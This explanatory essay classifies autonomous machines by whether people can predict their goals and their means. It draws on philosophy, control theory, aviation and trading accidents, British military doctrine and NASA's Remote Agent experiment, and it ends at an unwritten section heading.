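# Classifying autonomous machines by whether their goals or their means can be predicted

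## Goals, means and what it is to predict a machine

Engineers call a machine autonomous when it works for some time without a person guiding it. They classify such machines in many ways, often by how much a human still has to do. Another way is by whether people can predict the machine's goals, which are what it will try to bring about, and its means, which are how it will go about it. One can be predictable when the other is not. For example, a passenger who types a destination into a self-driving car knows where the car is going but not when it will change lanes. This classification bears on practical matters such as liability for an accident and the lawful use of a weapon.

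Suppose that a parcel has to get from a depot to a flat on the other side of a city. A conveyor belt could carry it along a fixed line at a fixed speed and drop it at the end. A self-driving van could also take it. The courier firm would enter the address, and the van's software would choose the streets, the lanes and when to pull out, and would choose again if a road was closed. A third, imaginary machine would accept the parcel and then decide for itself whether to deliver it. It might take the parcel to another address, or leave it in the depot and do some other job.

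The courier firm is the operator in each case, meaning the person or organisation that gives a machine its task and puts it to work. An operator need not have built the machine or written its software, and usually knows less about it than the people who did.

A goal is the state of affairs that a machine's behaviour tends to bring about or maintain. For the conveyor and the van, the goal is that the parcel is at the flat. (What a machine tends to bring about can differ from what its operator asked for, which is a separate problem.) This definition doesn't depend on a machine's inner workings, so even a thermostat has a goal. Ackoff (1971), in *Towards a System of Systems Concepts*, used a stricter definition. He credited a system with a goal only if it could respond to the same event in different ways until it got its result. A heating system that switches on below one temperature and off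 above it therefore had, in his terms, a function but no goal. The wider definition suits a question about forecasting, since people predict what heating systems will bring about as readily as what vans will.

Means are the actions and intermediate steps by which a machine reaches a goal. For the van, these are its turns, stops and lane changes, and any intermediate destinations. Even a bridge that the van spends ten minutes driving towards is one of the means, because the van goes there in order to reach the address.

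The van has weak autonomy, the capacity to choose the means to a goal that someone else has set. The imaginary machine has strong autonomy, the capacity to choose or revise its own goals as well as the means. Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, uses the same two terms and classes many current AI systems as weakly autonomous. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper from the University of Michigan, use the example of a driverless taxi to explain why people build such machines. The taxi would be no use to the public if riders had to specify its every action, and it must avoid collisions in less time than it takes to consult a human controller. They add that, for now, people still supply most of the goals.

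These terms draw on two senses of the word "autonomous". To an engineer, an autonomous machine is one that works without human guidance. To a philosopher, autonomy means governing oneself, and Yamada cites Kant, for whom a moral agent must lay down the principles of its own action. The van is autonomous only in the engineer's sense. Not all engineers keep to the first sense, however. bidt's *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from a Bavarian institute for digital research, quotes a German expert forum that defines an autonomous system as one that achieves a predetermined goal. It also quotes an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), that defines it as one that can modify its goal or its intended domain of use without outside intervention. The entry notes that the definitions contradict each other.

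Neither sense amounts to being unpredictable, though people often confuse the ideas. *Robot as Legal Person*, an article on whether the law should treat robots as persons, objects to this confusion because machines under direct human control can also produce results that nobody predicted.

### Predictable by whom, and in what detail

Whether a machine is predictable depends on who is forecasting its behaviour, what they know, how far ahead they forecast and in how much detail. Changing any of these can change the answer, so a complete claim that a machine is predictable specifies all four.

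Whether someone can predict what a machine will do depends heavily on what they know, as the examples in *Reframing AI Discourse* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2017) show. Johnson and Verdicchio describe AI research as the design of computational artefacts that can reach a goal although no human programmer has fully specified their course of action. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers does not fit this description, because its author settled every step when writing the code, and anyone who can read the code can work out what it will print. Their contrasting example is a trading program that buys shares in the best company available. The code contains all the criteria for "best", but the purchase also depends on data that arrive while the program runs. The code alone is therefore not enough to predict the purchase, but someone who also has the market data can apply the same criteria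 and name the company before the program buys.

Johnson and Verdicchio then let two companies tie for first place. If the program breaks ties alphabetically, the forecaster needs to learn only that rule. If it uses an ordinary random-number generator, which computes its numbers from a clock reading, she needs the mathematical function and the launch time to the millisecond, and even the generator's designer normally won't know the launch time. If it uses a device that registers which way a photon leaves a half-mirror, nobody can forecast the choice. All three versions share the same goal and nearly all of their code.

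They conclude that artefacts of this kind are unpredictable because their human users and observers lack knowledge, though they allow the photon as an exception. This conclusion is less reassuring than it may sound for software that learns, because its makers can lack that knowledge too. As bidt points out, developers who cannot explicitly program the right behaviour for each situation cannot always predict the behaviour either.

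How much of the van's behaviour someone can predict depends on what they know and when they know it. The customer knows the address and the firm's usual delivery times. A dispatcher with a live map knows which bridges are shut. An engineer with the software and a full recording of the van's sensor data might be able to reproduce every use of the brakes, but only after the trip. The recording does not exist before the van sets off, so the engineer cannot use it to predict, for example, that the van will brake for a cyclist who swerves in front of it.

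So at breakfast the firm can predict with fair confidence that the parcel will be at the flat by noon. It can also name a likely route, though a burst water main would change it. It cannot predict when the brakes will come on or how hard.

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) contains a thought experiment that closely fits this journey. A human and a Martian physicist, who can calculate the path of every particle, compete to predict what will happen after a telephone rings in Mrs Gardner's kitchen. The human hears her say that the caller is coming home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner and should pick up some wine. From this the human predicts that a car will stop on the drive within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle in a bag. The Martian makes the same prediction, but has to compute everything in between, including the braking that keeps the car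 from hitting another at an intersection five miles from the house. The human doesn't know about the intersection and doesn't need to, because many different drives would have ended at the same house.

The human treats the driver as a rational agent and works out what such an agent would do, given what it wants and knows. Dennett considers it a strength that this method ignores detail. But the method assumes the driver is competent, and he calls the prediction a bit risky. A courier firm that promises delivery by noon also assumes competence, based on test records rather than the lifetime among drivers that Dennett's human has.

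A coarse forecast can also rule things out. The owner of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, cannot say where on the floor it will be in five minutes, but Johnson and Verdicchio observe that she can be sure it will not climb the walls, because she can see that it has no parts to climb with. They argue that designers limit what every artefact can do through the sensors, moving parts and operations they give it, and that these limits hold even when it learns. That seems right, but how reassuring the limits are depends on the equipment. A program with free use of a networked computer can do far more than a vacuum cleaner with wheels and a motor, so its user can rule out much less with certainty.

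### Putting a number on it

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) offers a formal measure that has a place for the forecaster. One of its examples is close to the parcel van: a self-driving car is about to leave for the mountains in rain and fog, free to choose its route and its driving style, and the passengers want to know whether they will get there safely. The thing to forecast is the safe arrival. Nobody in the example tries to forecast the bends the car will take or how it will take them. In the simplest case, the measure of unpredictability is

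$$Q = \min_{\hat{p} \in F_b} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, S\big(\hat{p}(V \mid i, s, u),\, v\big) \right]$$

Here *i* is the job (this journey), *s* the system (this car) and *u* the user. *V* is the outcome of interest, such as safe arrival, and *v* is what happens. The forecast *p̂* gives a probability for each possible outcome, and *S* is a penalty that grows as the forecast and the event diverge. *F<sub>b</sub>* is the set of forecasting methods available to someone with a budget *b* of data, time and computing power. *Q* is the average penalty for the best of those methods. A forecaster with a larger budget can choose among more methods, so the same car on the same road can be more predictable to her than to someone with a smaller budget.

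The paper illustrates this with six imaginary driving systems, all with the same average performance of 62.5 per cent. One does worse as the road gets more winding, and a simple curve with windingness as its only variable predicts its results well. Another's results depend on fog in the same way. Predicting the results of two more requires both variables. For the last two, neither variable nor any simple combination of them helps much, so a passenger can do little better than guess how well the system will drive.

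Some unpredictability remains no matter how many resources a forecaster has. If a coin lands heads seven times in ten, a forecaster who knows this exactly still incurs an average penalty of 0.21 on the Brier score, a standard measure that squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. A system that always fails has an unpredictability score of zero, so the paper recommends that designers trade predictability off against performance.

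All six systems are heading for their destination, and an operator could easily name the goal of each. They differ in whether she can tell which journeys will go wrong. Predicting a machine's goal is therefore different from predicting that the machine will attain it, though the distinction can be easy to miss in the parcel story. Anyone who calls the van's arrival predictable is making both predictions.

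### The four combinations

For a given forecaster, there are four possible combinations of answers to whether a machine's goals can be predicted and whether its means can be. The forecaster here is the operator before the machine starts work, who knows the design in general but doesn't have the data the sensors will collect. The level of detail is the single manoeuvre. Means count as predictable if the operator, once told the goal, could list the manoeuvres that will lead to it.

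| What the operator can predict | Example |
|---|---|
| Both goal and means | A conveyor that carries parcels along a fixed line |
| Goal only | A self-driving van with an address to reach |
| Means only | A cart on a single track that picks its own stop |
| Neither | A machine that decides for itself whether to deliver |

The cart is the reason for the condition that the forecaster be told the goal. Nobody knows which stop the cart will pick, so nobody can predict how far along the track it will run. Once the stop is known, there is only one way to get there. Without the condition, the "means only" row would be nearly empty, because a forecaster who doesn't know a machine's goal can seldom predict what it will do next.

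A machine's row in the table depends on who is forecasting and in how much detail, as well as on the machine itself. The van's means are as predictable as its goal if the question is only whether it will keep to public roads. The conveyor becomes unpredictable when its operator is asked to forecast the minute at which a bearing will seize.

The table organises several literatures, among them military doctrine, the theory of agents, philosophy and AI safety. It is not an established standard and has no founding text. ISO/IEC deal with autonomy and predictability in separate clauses of their standard. The nearest forerunner is a table in which Ackoff classified systems by their behaviour and outcome. His heating system has determined behaviour and a fixed outcome. An electronic rat in a maze chooses its behaviour, but its outcome is also fixed. A computer that can play noughts and crosses or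 draughts chooses its moves, but an outside instruction usually determines which game it plays. Ackoff called such a system purposive. He called human beings purposeful because they choose ends as well as means.

Ackoff's table has no row for a system that chooses its outcome but not its behaviour, which is where the cart on its track would belong. He also classified systems by whether they choose, not by whether anyone can predict them. The rat in his maze example turns right when it hits a wall, tries the opposite direction if that way is blocked, and goes back the way it came if that fails too. In Ackoff's terms the rat is choosing, but anyone with a plan of the maze could draw its path in advance.

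## Automated systems: both goal and means predictable

An automated system is a machine that follows fixed rules, so someone who knows the rules and the inputs can in principle work out its output. British military doctrine uses a similar definition. The conveyor in the parcel depot is an automated system, and so are lifts and most thermostats. The operator can foresee both what the machine will achieve and how.

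### A thermostat, step by step

Suppose that a programmable thermostat controls an electric heater. The householder has set it to 20 °C from seven until nine in the morning and to 16 °C for the rest of the day. Once a minute the thermostat reads its clock, looks up the target for that time and compares the target with the room temperature. If the room is more than half a degree too cold, the heater goes on. If it is more than half a degree too warm, the heater goes off. Anywhere between, the heater stays as it is, because otherwise it would click on and off all morning. While the target is 20 °C, the complete set of responses is:

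| Room temperature | If the heater is off | If the heater is on |
|---|---|---|
| Below 19.5 °C | Switch on | Stay on |
| 19.5 to 20.5 °C | Stay off | Stay on |
| Above 20.5 °C | Stay off | Switch off |

At 6.59 the room is at 17 °C and the heater is off. At seven the target rises to 20 °C and the heater comes on. It stays on until the room passes 20.5 °C, then stays off until the room cools to just below 19.5 °C. At 20 °C the heater may be on or off, depending on whether the room is warming or cooling. A forecaster therefore needs to know the heater's present state as well as the time and the temperature.

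The householder can't predict at bedtime when the heater will first switch off, because she doesn't know how cold the night will be. But she can list in advance what the thermostat will do for every possible reading. Without the requirement that responses can be listed in advance, the words "in principle" would make the definition too broad. It would include the delivery van, because an engineer might reconstruct its braking after a trip, even though nobody could have listed its response to every possible street scene beforehand.

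*A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (Sifakis, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same distinction. It calls a controller static if its designers can work out all its possible interactions with its surroundings, and gives thermostats, lifts and flight controllers as examples. Nobody can do this for chess in practice, so a chess program needs a dynamic controller, which computes its replies during the game.

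In *Autonomous Systems – An Architectural Characterization* (2018), the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis uses the thermostat to explain where automation stops and autonomy starts. He divides autonomy into five functions: interpreting sensor data, keeping a model of the surroundings, choosing among goals, planning, and adapting through learning and reasoning. An autonomous machine performs at least one of them. The thermostat performs none, because its goals are fixed, its explicit controller only switches between two modes, and a temperature reading needs no interpretation. A chess-playing robot, in contrast, has to work out the position of the pieces from camera images and choose a strategy.

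This test is based on what a machine does, and people may be able to predict even a machine that adapts. A thermostat that learned when the household gets up would be adapting, and so would count as autonomous to some degree, but after a month its owner might predict it as well as one she had programmed herself.

### Rules that nobody can follow to the end

A program is deterministic if the same starting state and the same inputs always produce the same output. It may seem that anyone who has such a program and its inputs can predict what it will do, but often they can't. The program may be too large, or take too many steps, for a person to trace. Even a very short program can defeat a forecaster if small differences in its inputs grow quickly. One example repeats a single line of arithmetic, starting from a number between 0 and 1:

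$$x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1 - x_n)$$

On average, the gap between two nearby starting values roughly doubles at each step. Two values that differ by a millionth will usually produce unrelated results after twenty or thirty steps. Someone who knows the rule perfectly but has measured the starting value to only six decimal places can therefore predict the first few results well but cannot predict the fortieth.

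Prediction also has a mathematical limit, because no general procedure can decide what an arbitrary program will do, however much time and computing power it has. The best-known case is the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. It goes back to a proof that Alan Turing published in 1936.

If a checker could solve this problem for every program and every input, a programmer could use it to build another program, called Contrary. Contrary takes the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If the answer is yes, Contrary loops forever, and if the answer is no, it stops. When Contrary receives its own text, it therefore loops forever if the checker's answer is that it will stop, and stops if the answer is that it will loop. The checker is wrong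 either way, so it cannot exist.

Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in 1953 to every property of what a program computes, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. For example, suppose that a checker could tell whether any given program will ever switch on a heater. If we add a last line that switches on a heater to a program that has nothing to do with heaters, the new program switches it on only if the original program stops. The checker would therefore also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Rice's theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as how many lines it has, or about what the program does in its first thousand steps, which anyone can check by running it that far.

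These theorems rule out a method that is right about every program, but it is still possible to prove things about a particular program. If the thermostat's sensor reports tenths of a degree from 5.0 to 34.9, the 1,440 minutes in a day, 300 possible readings and two heater states make 864,000 combinations, which a laptop can check very quickly. Engineers can't check larger programs case by case, but they can make proofs easier by, for instance, putting a fixed limit on every loop. They can also use checking tools that sometimes return "don't know", which the theorems allow.

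The main obstacle to verifying a machine like the van is probably the lack of a precise specification, not the halting problem. Sifakis and colleagues point out that verification needs such a specification to compare with a model of the system's behaviour. Engineers can write one for a lift, but not for a system that interprets images or language, because nobody has an exact mathematical definition of, say, what a pedestrian looks like.

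### Surprised users

The people who use a machine may not be able to predict its behavior even when its designers can. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, studied how airline pilots work with cockpit automation and heard questions such as "What is it doing now?" They call it an automation surprise when the automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did. One common cause is mode error. A mode is a setting that changes how a machine responds, and a mode error is an action that would have been right in a different mode.

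On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, hit a seawall while landing at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died, and 49 people on board were seriously hurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) reconstructs the approach. The aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying it selected an autopilot mode to bring it down faster. Because the aircraft was below the altitude set in the system, the autopilot started a climb instead. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and moved the thrust levers to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power to keep a chosen speed, into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

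Roger Cox, who worked on the investigation, writes in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that the levers stayed at idle for seventy seconds while the speed fell from 169 to 109 knots. The crew had selected 137. All three pilots later told investigators that they had expected the autothrottle to engage by itself and keep the aircraft at that speed. Cox writes that the automation "worked exactly as designed". The autothrottle had a feature that normally engaged it when the speed fell too low, but the feature did not work in HOLD.

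Boeing created this exception so that pilots could adjust the engines without switching off the autothrottle. KQED, a Californian broadcaster, reported that American and European regulators had warned the company about the problem. Yet Cox found that many 777 pilots did not know about the exception. Boeing's manual was unclear about it, and the training slides left it out. One instructor at the airline had encountered it several times in flight and taught it to his students, including the pilot flying that day. Telling someone a rule once may therefore not be enough if they have to recall it during a difficult landing.

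Woods and Sarter found that automation surprises are most likely when the automation changes something without a direct instruction, the user doesn't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback. The accident fits all three conditions. The feedback was the word HOLD in green on a display in front of each pilot.

The crew were wrong about the goal as well as the means. They thought the autothrottle was keeping the aircraft at 137 knots, but in HOLD it was no longer controlling speed. On an aircraft like this, changing the mode can change the goal, so a pilot who has lost track of the mode may not be able to predict the goal or the means.

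The NTSB found that the probable causes were the crew's handling of the descent and their failure to monitor the speed. It listed the automation's complexity and poor explanations of it by Boeing and Asiana as contributing factors. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked the aviation regulator for better training and a review of how the 777 controls its speed. Either could make the aircraft more predictable to its pilots, since training could change what they know and the review could lead to changes in the aircraft.

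Woods and Sarter had often heard designers say of such cases that the system performed as designed. They consider this response inadequate because it treats the machine and its users as separate components, when safety depends on how well the two work together. Their criticism seems fair, but the designers' statement can still be true. The autothrottle was an automated system to an engineer who knew about the exception, but not to the three pilots relying on it.

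### Predictable parts, unpredicted whole

A heater that keeps a room at 20 °C is easy to predict, and so is an air conditioner that keeps it at 18 °C. If both run in the same room, they will work against each other all day, and someone who knows about only one of them would not expect this. Large software systems contain thousands of individually predictable parts, and their maintainers often know only a few of these parts.

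Knight Capital, an American broker, lost over $460 million in this way on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the American securities regulator, explains what went wrong. (Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.) The firm's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had originally stopped Power Peg from sending more orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again.

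In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. When orders with the flag arrived on 1 August, those seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the counter that would have stopped it was no longer there.

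The faulty code processed only 212 customer orders. In about 45 minutes it turned them into more than four million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 19,000 trades for each order. Knight ended up with unwanted net purchases of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and net sales of about $3.15 billion in others. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly. This made matters worse, because those servers then began to run Power Peg too.

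None of this required chance or learning. Someone who knew about the missed server, the reused flag and the moved counter could have worked out on paper what would happen. Nobody at Knight connected these facts, although an internal system sent 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the losses.

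So a well-informed person could have predicted the losses, though nobody did. Such a person may not exist in a large firm, where the relevant knowledge can be spread over several teams and many years, and some of it may have been lost when staff left. A firm that wants its software to be predictable has to bring that knowledge together before it switches the software on. What a program's makers knew can also matter in court, as it did in *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case about trades between deterministic programs.

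### Can a deterministic machine be autonomous?

Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991), in *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, argue that a machine can be both deterministic and autonomous. They observe that most people would call a dog autonomous but not a chess computer. They reject the explanation that the dog is unpredictable and the computer isn't, because on what they call the standard scientific view, both obey deterministic laws (setting aside quantum effects, which they consider irrelevant at this scale). They add that chaos, in which simple deterministic rules produce unpredictable behaviour, shows that a deterministic system can be unpredictable.

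They conclude that the difference lies in the goals. A chess computer has only one top-level goal, to win at chess, and everything else it does serves that goal. An autonomous system has several top-level goals and selects which one to pursue. Some of these goals should be homeostatic, meaning the system has to maintain a state of affairs and not just reach it once. They compare asking a child to do the dishes with telling a maid to make sure there are always clean dishes in the cupboard. A deterministic machine can have goals of both kinds and can choose among them.

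Covrigaru and Lindsay argue that a machine can be autonomous even if it can only choose from a list of goals that someone else wrote, though many people would dispute this. They say a choice can be a system's own without being new. Someone who decides between watching television and going to the cinema is making an autonomous decision even if she already had both options in mind. They also argue that no deterministic system can have truly new goals, because it either gets them from outside or derives them from goals it already has. They don't think generating goals at random would make a machine autonomous.

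This is a good reply to the view that an autonomous machine's goals must come from nowhere. It is less convincing against someone who requires only that a machine be able to revise its goals in light of what it learns, because a machine with a fixed list of goals cannot do that, however freely it chooses among them.

Covrigaru and Lindsay's criterion for autonomy also gives different results from a test of predictability. A home energy controller, for example, might have to keep the rooms warm, the water hot and a battery charged, following a fixed order of priority when there isn't enough power for all three. It has several homeostatic top-level goals and selects among them, so it meets their main conditions for autonomy, but a householder who has read the list of priorities can predict everything it will do. Covrigaru and Lindsay could accept this result, since they regard autonomy as a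 matter of degree and as "in the eye of the beholder".

For the householder, the controller is an automated system because she can foresee what it will do. Being deterministic doesn't guarantee this, since Knight's router was deterministic too. A machine can also be automated in this sense without being deterministic. Suppose an electricity company asks for thermostats that wait a random number of seconds, up to sixty, before switching a heater on, so that a whole street doesn't draw power at once. Nobody can predict the exact second the heater will start, but the householder can still predict that it will start within about a minute of the room getting too cold, and that the room will be warm by breakfast.

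## Systems given a goal and left to choose the means

Many of the machines that engineers call autonomous choose how to reach a goal that their operator sets. A courier firm, for example, knows where its autonomous van is going but cannot list the van's every response in advance, the way a householder could for her thermostat.

### A definition that nothing satisfied

The Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Joint Doctrine Note 2/11, 2011) defines automated and autonomous aircraft in terms close to the first two rows of the table. An automated aircraft follows pre-defined rules, which make its output predictable. An autonomous aircraft understands "higher level intent and direction" and can choose among several courses of action to bring about a desired state, without depending on human oversight. Its overall activity will be predictable, but "individual actions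 may not be".

For instance, a commander might tell such an aircraft to find out whether a convoy has crossed a river. She can predict that it will fly to the river and look, but not which bank it will approach from or how long it will circle while a cloud passes.

But the same document also requires an autonomous aircraft to understand its situation as well as a human does. No technology could provide this in 2011, so the Ministry of Defence concluded that no unmanned aircraft in service or in development was autonomous. An aircraft that flew a mission from take-off to landing without human intervention was only "fully automated". Manufacturers would probably describe aircraft with very complex control rules as autonomous, but these too would be automated if someone could show that they followed rules and lacked human-level understanding.

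The courier's van fits no category under these conditions. Its software follows rules and understands a street far less well than a person does, which makes the van automated. But an automated machine is supposed to have predictable output, and nobody at the firm can predict when the van will brake. A machine that can choose among actions can surprise its operator even if it understands the world less well than she does.

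Joint Doctrine Publication 0-30.2 replaced the note in 2017 but kept its definition. In April 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence complained that the definition differed from those most other governments used, and that this made it harder for Britain to take part in international debates about autonomous weapons. The committee wanted a new definition within eight months, but the government said it had no plans to change the old one. In December 2023 another Lords committee, on AI in weapon systems, asked for a definition that officials could use in practice. The government replied that it did not intend to adopt one. A definition that no existing system meets can be convenient for a government under pressure about autonomous weapons, because the government can truthfully say that it has none by that definition.

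### Delegating a result

Falcone and Castelfranchi had already described the same category in terms of delegation. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999) distinguishes close delegation, where an order specifies every step, from open delegation, where it specifies less, and perhaps only a result. Someone who receives an open order has to work out how to bring the result about.

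People sometimes delegate openly to save time or because they lack a skill. Falcone and Castelfranchi stress that clients also do so because they don't know enough about the world. Part of a plan may depend on local and recent information that nobody has when the client gives the order. They add that delegating to an autonomous agent always leaves something open, because the agent must at least monitor and adjust its own actions. But the better an agent is at solving problems and choosing among alternatives, the more likely its solution is to differ from the one the client had in mind.

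Castelfranchi and Falcone have changed their name for the van's kind of freedom. In 1999 they used "executive autonomy" for an agent that can decide only how to execute a plan it has received in full, such as a driver who has to follow a fixed list of streets, and "planning autonomy" for one that can choose its own plan. In *From Automaticity to Autonomy* (2003), they use "executive autonomy" for freedom over means but not over goals, which is the same as weak autonomy and is what the van has.

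### Is a self-driving car automated or autonomous?

The American defence analyst Paul Scharre, who helped shape the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, has answered this question both ways. His *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014) describes a range of increasingly complex machines. Toasters and old mechanical thermostats are "automatic". Self-driving cars and programmable thermostats, which follow more complex rules, are "automated". People sometimes reserve "autonomous" for machines whose behaviour nobody could predict directly from their code, such as robots that teach themselves or the Nest thermostat, which learns its owner's habits.

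On this scale a thermostat can be autonomous while a car that drives itself through a city is not. A few months later, however, Scharre (2015) gives the same list in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* and then describes an "autonomous car" that drives itself to a destination chosen by a person. In his book *Army of None* (2018), he uses the self-driving car to illustrate autonomy. He explains that researchers often call autonomous systems "goal-oriented" because the user specifies the goal and the system has some flexibility in how to reach it.

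Scharre argues that people use the word "autonomy" for three things: how far a human controls the machine, how complex the machine is, and which task it performs. A self-driving car can therefore be both automated in its complexity and autonomous in the task of driving. A reader who sees only the label can't tell which meaning the writer intends. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) also admit that there are no clear boundaries between the degrees of complexity.

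The goal-oriented definition fits the van much better than the test of whether someone can predict a machine's behaviour from its code. A thermostat that has learned its owner's habits may follow a schedule that is not in its original program, but it can only switch a heater on or off. The van could choose from a vast range of manoeuvres even if engineers had written every rule it follows.

### From an address to a turn of the wheel

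*What Is an Intelligent System?* (Molina, 2026) uses the term "abstraction gap" for the distance between what a user asks for and what a machine must do. When a passenger says "take me to the airport", a self-driving car has to turn this into acceleration, braking and steering. A wider gap leaves more of this translation to the machine. A thermostat's gap is narrow because it only has to compare the temperature with a target.

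To cross a wide gap, a machine usually needs a model, which represents the present situation and what each available action would lead to. Suppose that the van's model contains five streets:

| Street | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Depot to bridge | 7 |
| Depot to market | 4 |
| Market to bridge | 2 |
| Bridge to flat | 5 |
| Market to flat | 10 |

The van then searches for a plan. The route over the bridge takes 12 minutes and the route through the market takes 14. Going to the market first and then over the bridge takes only 11, so the van chooses that route. In general, a planner of this kind solves the problem

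$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} c(s_{t-1}, a_t) \quad \text{such that } s_t = T(s_{t-1}, a_t) \text{ and } s_n \in G$$

Here *s*<sub>0</sub> is the starting situation, *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a<sub>n</sub>* are the actions in the plan, and *c* is the cost of each action. *T* is the model, which gives the situation that follows from each action in each situation, and *G* is the set of situations that count as reaching the goal. For the van, the situations are places, the actions are streets, the costs are minutes, and *G* contains only the flat. The operator supplies *G*, and the planner finds the actions and how many are needed.

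Next the van carries out its plan and checks the results. When it reaches the market after four minutes, its cameras show that a burst water main has closed the street to the bridge. The van deletes that street from its model and searches again from where it is. Driving straight to the flat would take another 10 minutes and going back through the depot would take 16, so it drives straight there and arrives 14 minutes after setting out.

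If the van's model had included the burst main at the start, the van would have gone directly from the depot to the bridge and arrived after 12. A dispatcher who has heard about the closure and wrongly assumes that it is in the van's model will predict the wrong streets. To predict the route, she needs to know what the model contains as well as the actual state of the roads.

Some machines act without searching, using a learned policy, which is a function (usually a neural network) that maps the current situation to an action. Training sets the function's parameters, for instance by rewarding good results in a simulator. A machine can also combine both methods. For example, it might search for a route and use a learned policy to judge a gap in traffic. Molina describes a car with a route planner, which also requests trajectories and speeds, and a driving controller, which turns these requests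 into movements of the wheel and pedals. The planner is in effect the controller's user, so a trajectory that is part of the planner's means is a goal for the controller.

The surroundings also change while the machine is acting. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, compares this to a game in which the machine controls only its own moves and must anticipate the other player's. He counts avoiding collisions among the goals a machine must satisfy all the time, which Covrigaru and Lindsay called homeostatic. The courier firm enters only the address, but the van's developers have built in other goals. Molina points out that a machine may refuse a request that conflicts with such goals. For example, a passenger can't order a self-driving car to ignore traffic laws. An operator who knows these permanent goals can rule out many actions, even when she can't predict which of the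 rest the machine will choose.

### Why the actions come as a surprise

An autonomous machine often encounters something its operator did not know about, such as a cyclist swerving in front of a driverless van. When the van brakes, it may be following a rule that everyone at the firm knows.

A chess program can surprise an opponent even if she knows the rules, can see the whole board and has read the program. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so the next three moves by each player can go in about 1.8 billion ways, and the program can examine far more of these than she can. If it follows fixed rules, she could find out its next move by running a copy on an equally fast computer, but the computer would then be making the forecast for her. Even without the copy, she can predict that the program will probably beat her.

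Learning produces another kind of surprise because it can give a machine behaviour that nobody wrote. Sifakis observes that the behaviour of learning systems comes from the interaction of millions of parameters rather than from explicit rules. Suppose that developers train the van on recordings of human drivers, many of whom edge forward at junctions before they have a clear view. The van may learn to do the same. The developers wrote no code for edging forward and could read through the parameters without finding it, so they would probably discover it by watching the van at junctions.

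These causes call for different remedies, and all of them can affect a single machine. A live traffic feed helps the dispatcher predict a detour but not a learned habit. Faster computers help predict the result of a deep search if the forecaster has the program and its inputs. Tests can expose a learned habit, but only if someone thinks to test a situation in which it appears.

### Remote Agent

Spacecraft controllers traditionally send a probe a list of timed commands written and checked on Earth. In May 1999 NASA tried sending goals instead. For parts of one week, a program called Remote Agent controlled the probe Deep Space 1. The goals included running the probe's experimental ion engine and taking pictures of asteroids for navigation, and Remote Agent had to work out the commands to achieve them.

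It had three main parts. A planner produced a timetable that respected the spacecraft's limits, such as the need to turn away from its thrusting direction to take some pictures. An executive converted the timetable into detailed commands and carried them out. A diagnostic program called Livingstone compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft's components. If the two did not match, it identified the component that had probably failed and suggested a remedy.

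This design made testing difficult. Engineers can compare a fixed list of commands with the list they intended, but a planner can meet the same goals with many different acceptable timetables. The engineers therefore wrote software to check whether each plan satisfied the constraints. They also ran Remote Agent on a series of ground simulators, some of which closely resembled the spacecraft's computer.

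In 1997 a NASA team examined part of the executive with a model checker, a program that explores every order in which the steps of several simultaneous processes can occur. To make this feasible, the team checked a simplified model of the software. They found five errors, including one in which a process could miss a signal. The process would check for the signal, find none and prepare to wait. If the signal arrived between the check and the wait, the process would wait for a signal that had already arrived.

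During the flight tests, NASA simulated several faults to see how Remote Agent would respond. In one, the camera seemed to be stuck on, and the planner made a new plan to account for this. In another, a thruster seemed to be stuck shut, and Remote Agent switched to a way of controlling the spacecraft that did not need that thruster.

A real fault occurred on the second day. The plan required the ion engine to stop, but the command never came because two processes in the executive were each waiting for the other. This was caused by an error of the same kind as the missed signal, in a different part of the code. The error depended on such unlikely timing that it had not shown up in the ground tests. Controllers ended the test, found the cause and ran a shorter test on 21 May. NASA judged that the two tests together had met all the experiment's objectives.

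Remote Agent's plan was sound, but the ordinary software that carried it out failed. The same failure could have happened in a machine that followed a fixed list of commands. So a machine that chooses its own means can still be unpredictable in the way that Knight Capital's router was, as well as in the ways that come from that choice.

Remote Agent also shows how demanding the British definition is. It received goals, chose among courses of action and changed its plans when something broke, without a person approving each step. Under the 2011 doctrine it would still have been an automated system, because it had a model of one spacecraft and nothing resembling a human's understanding of the world.

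### A coding agent and a fixed workflow

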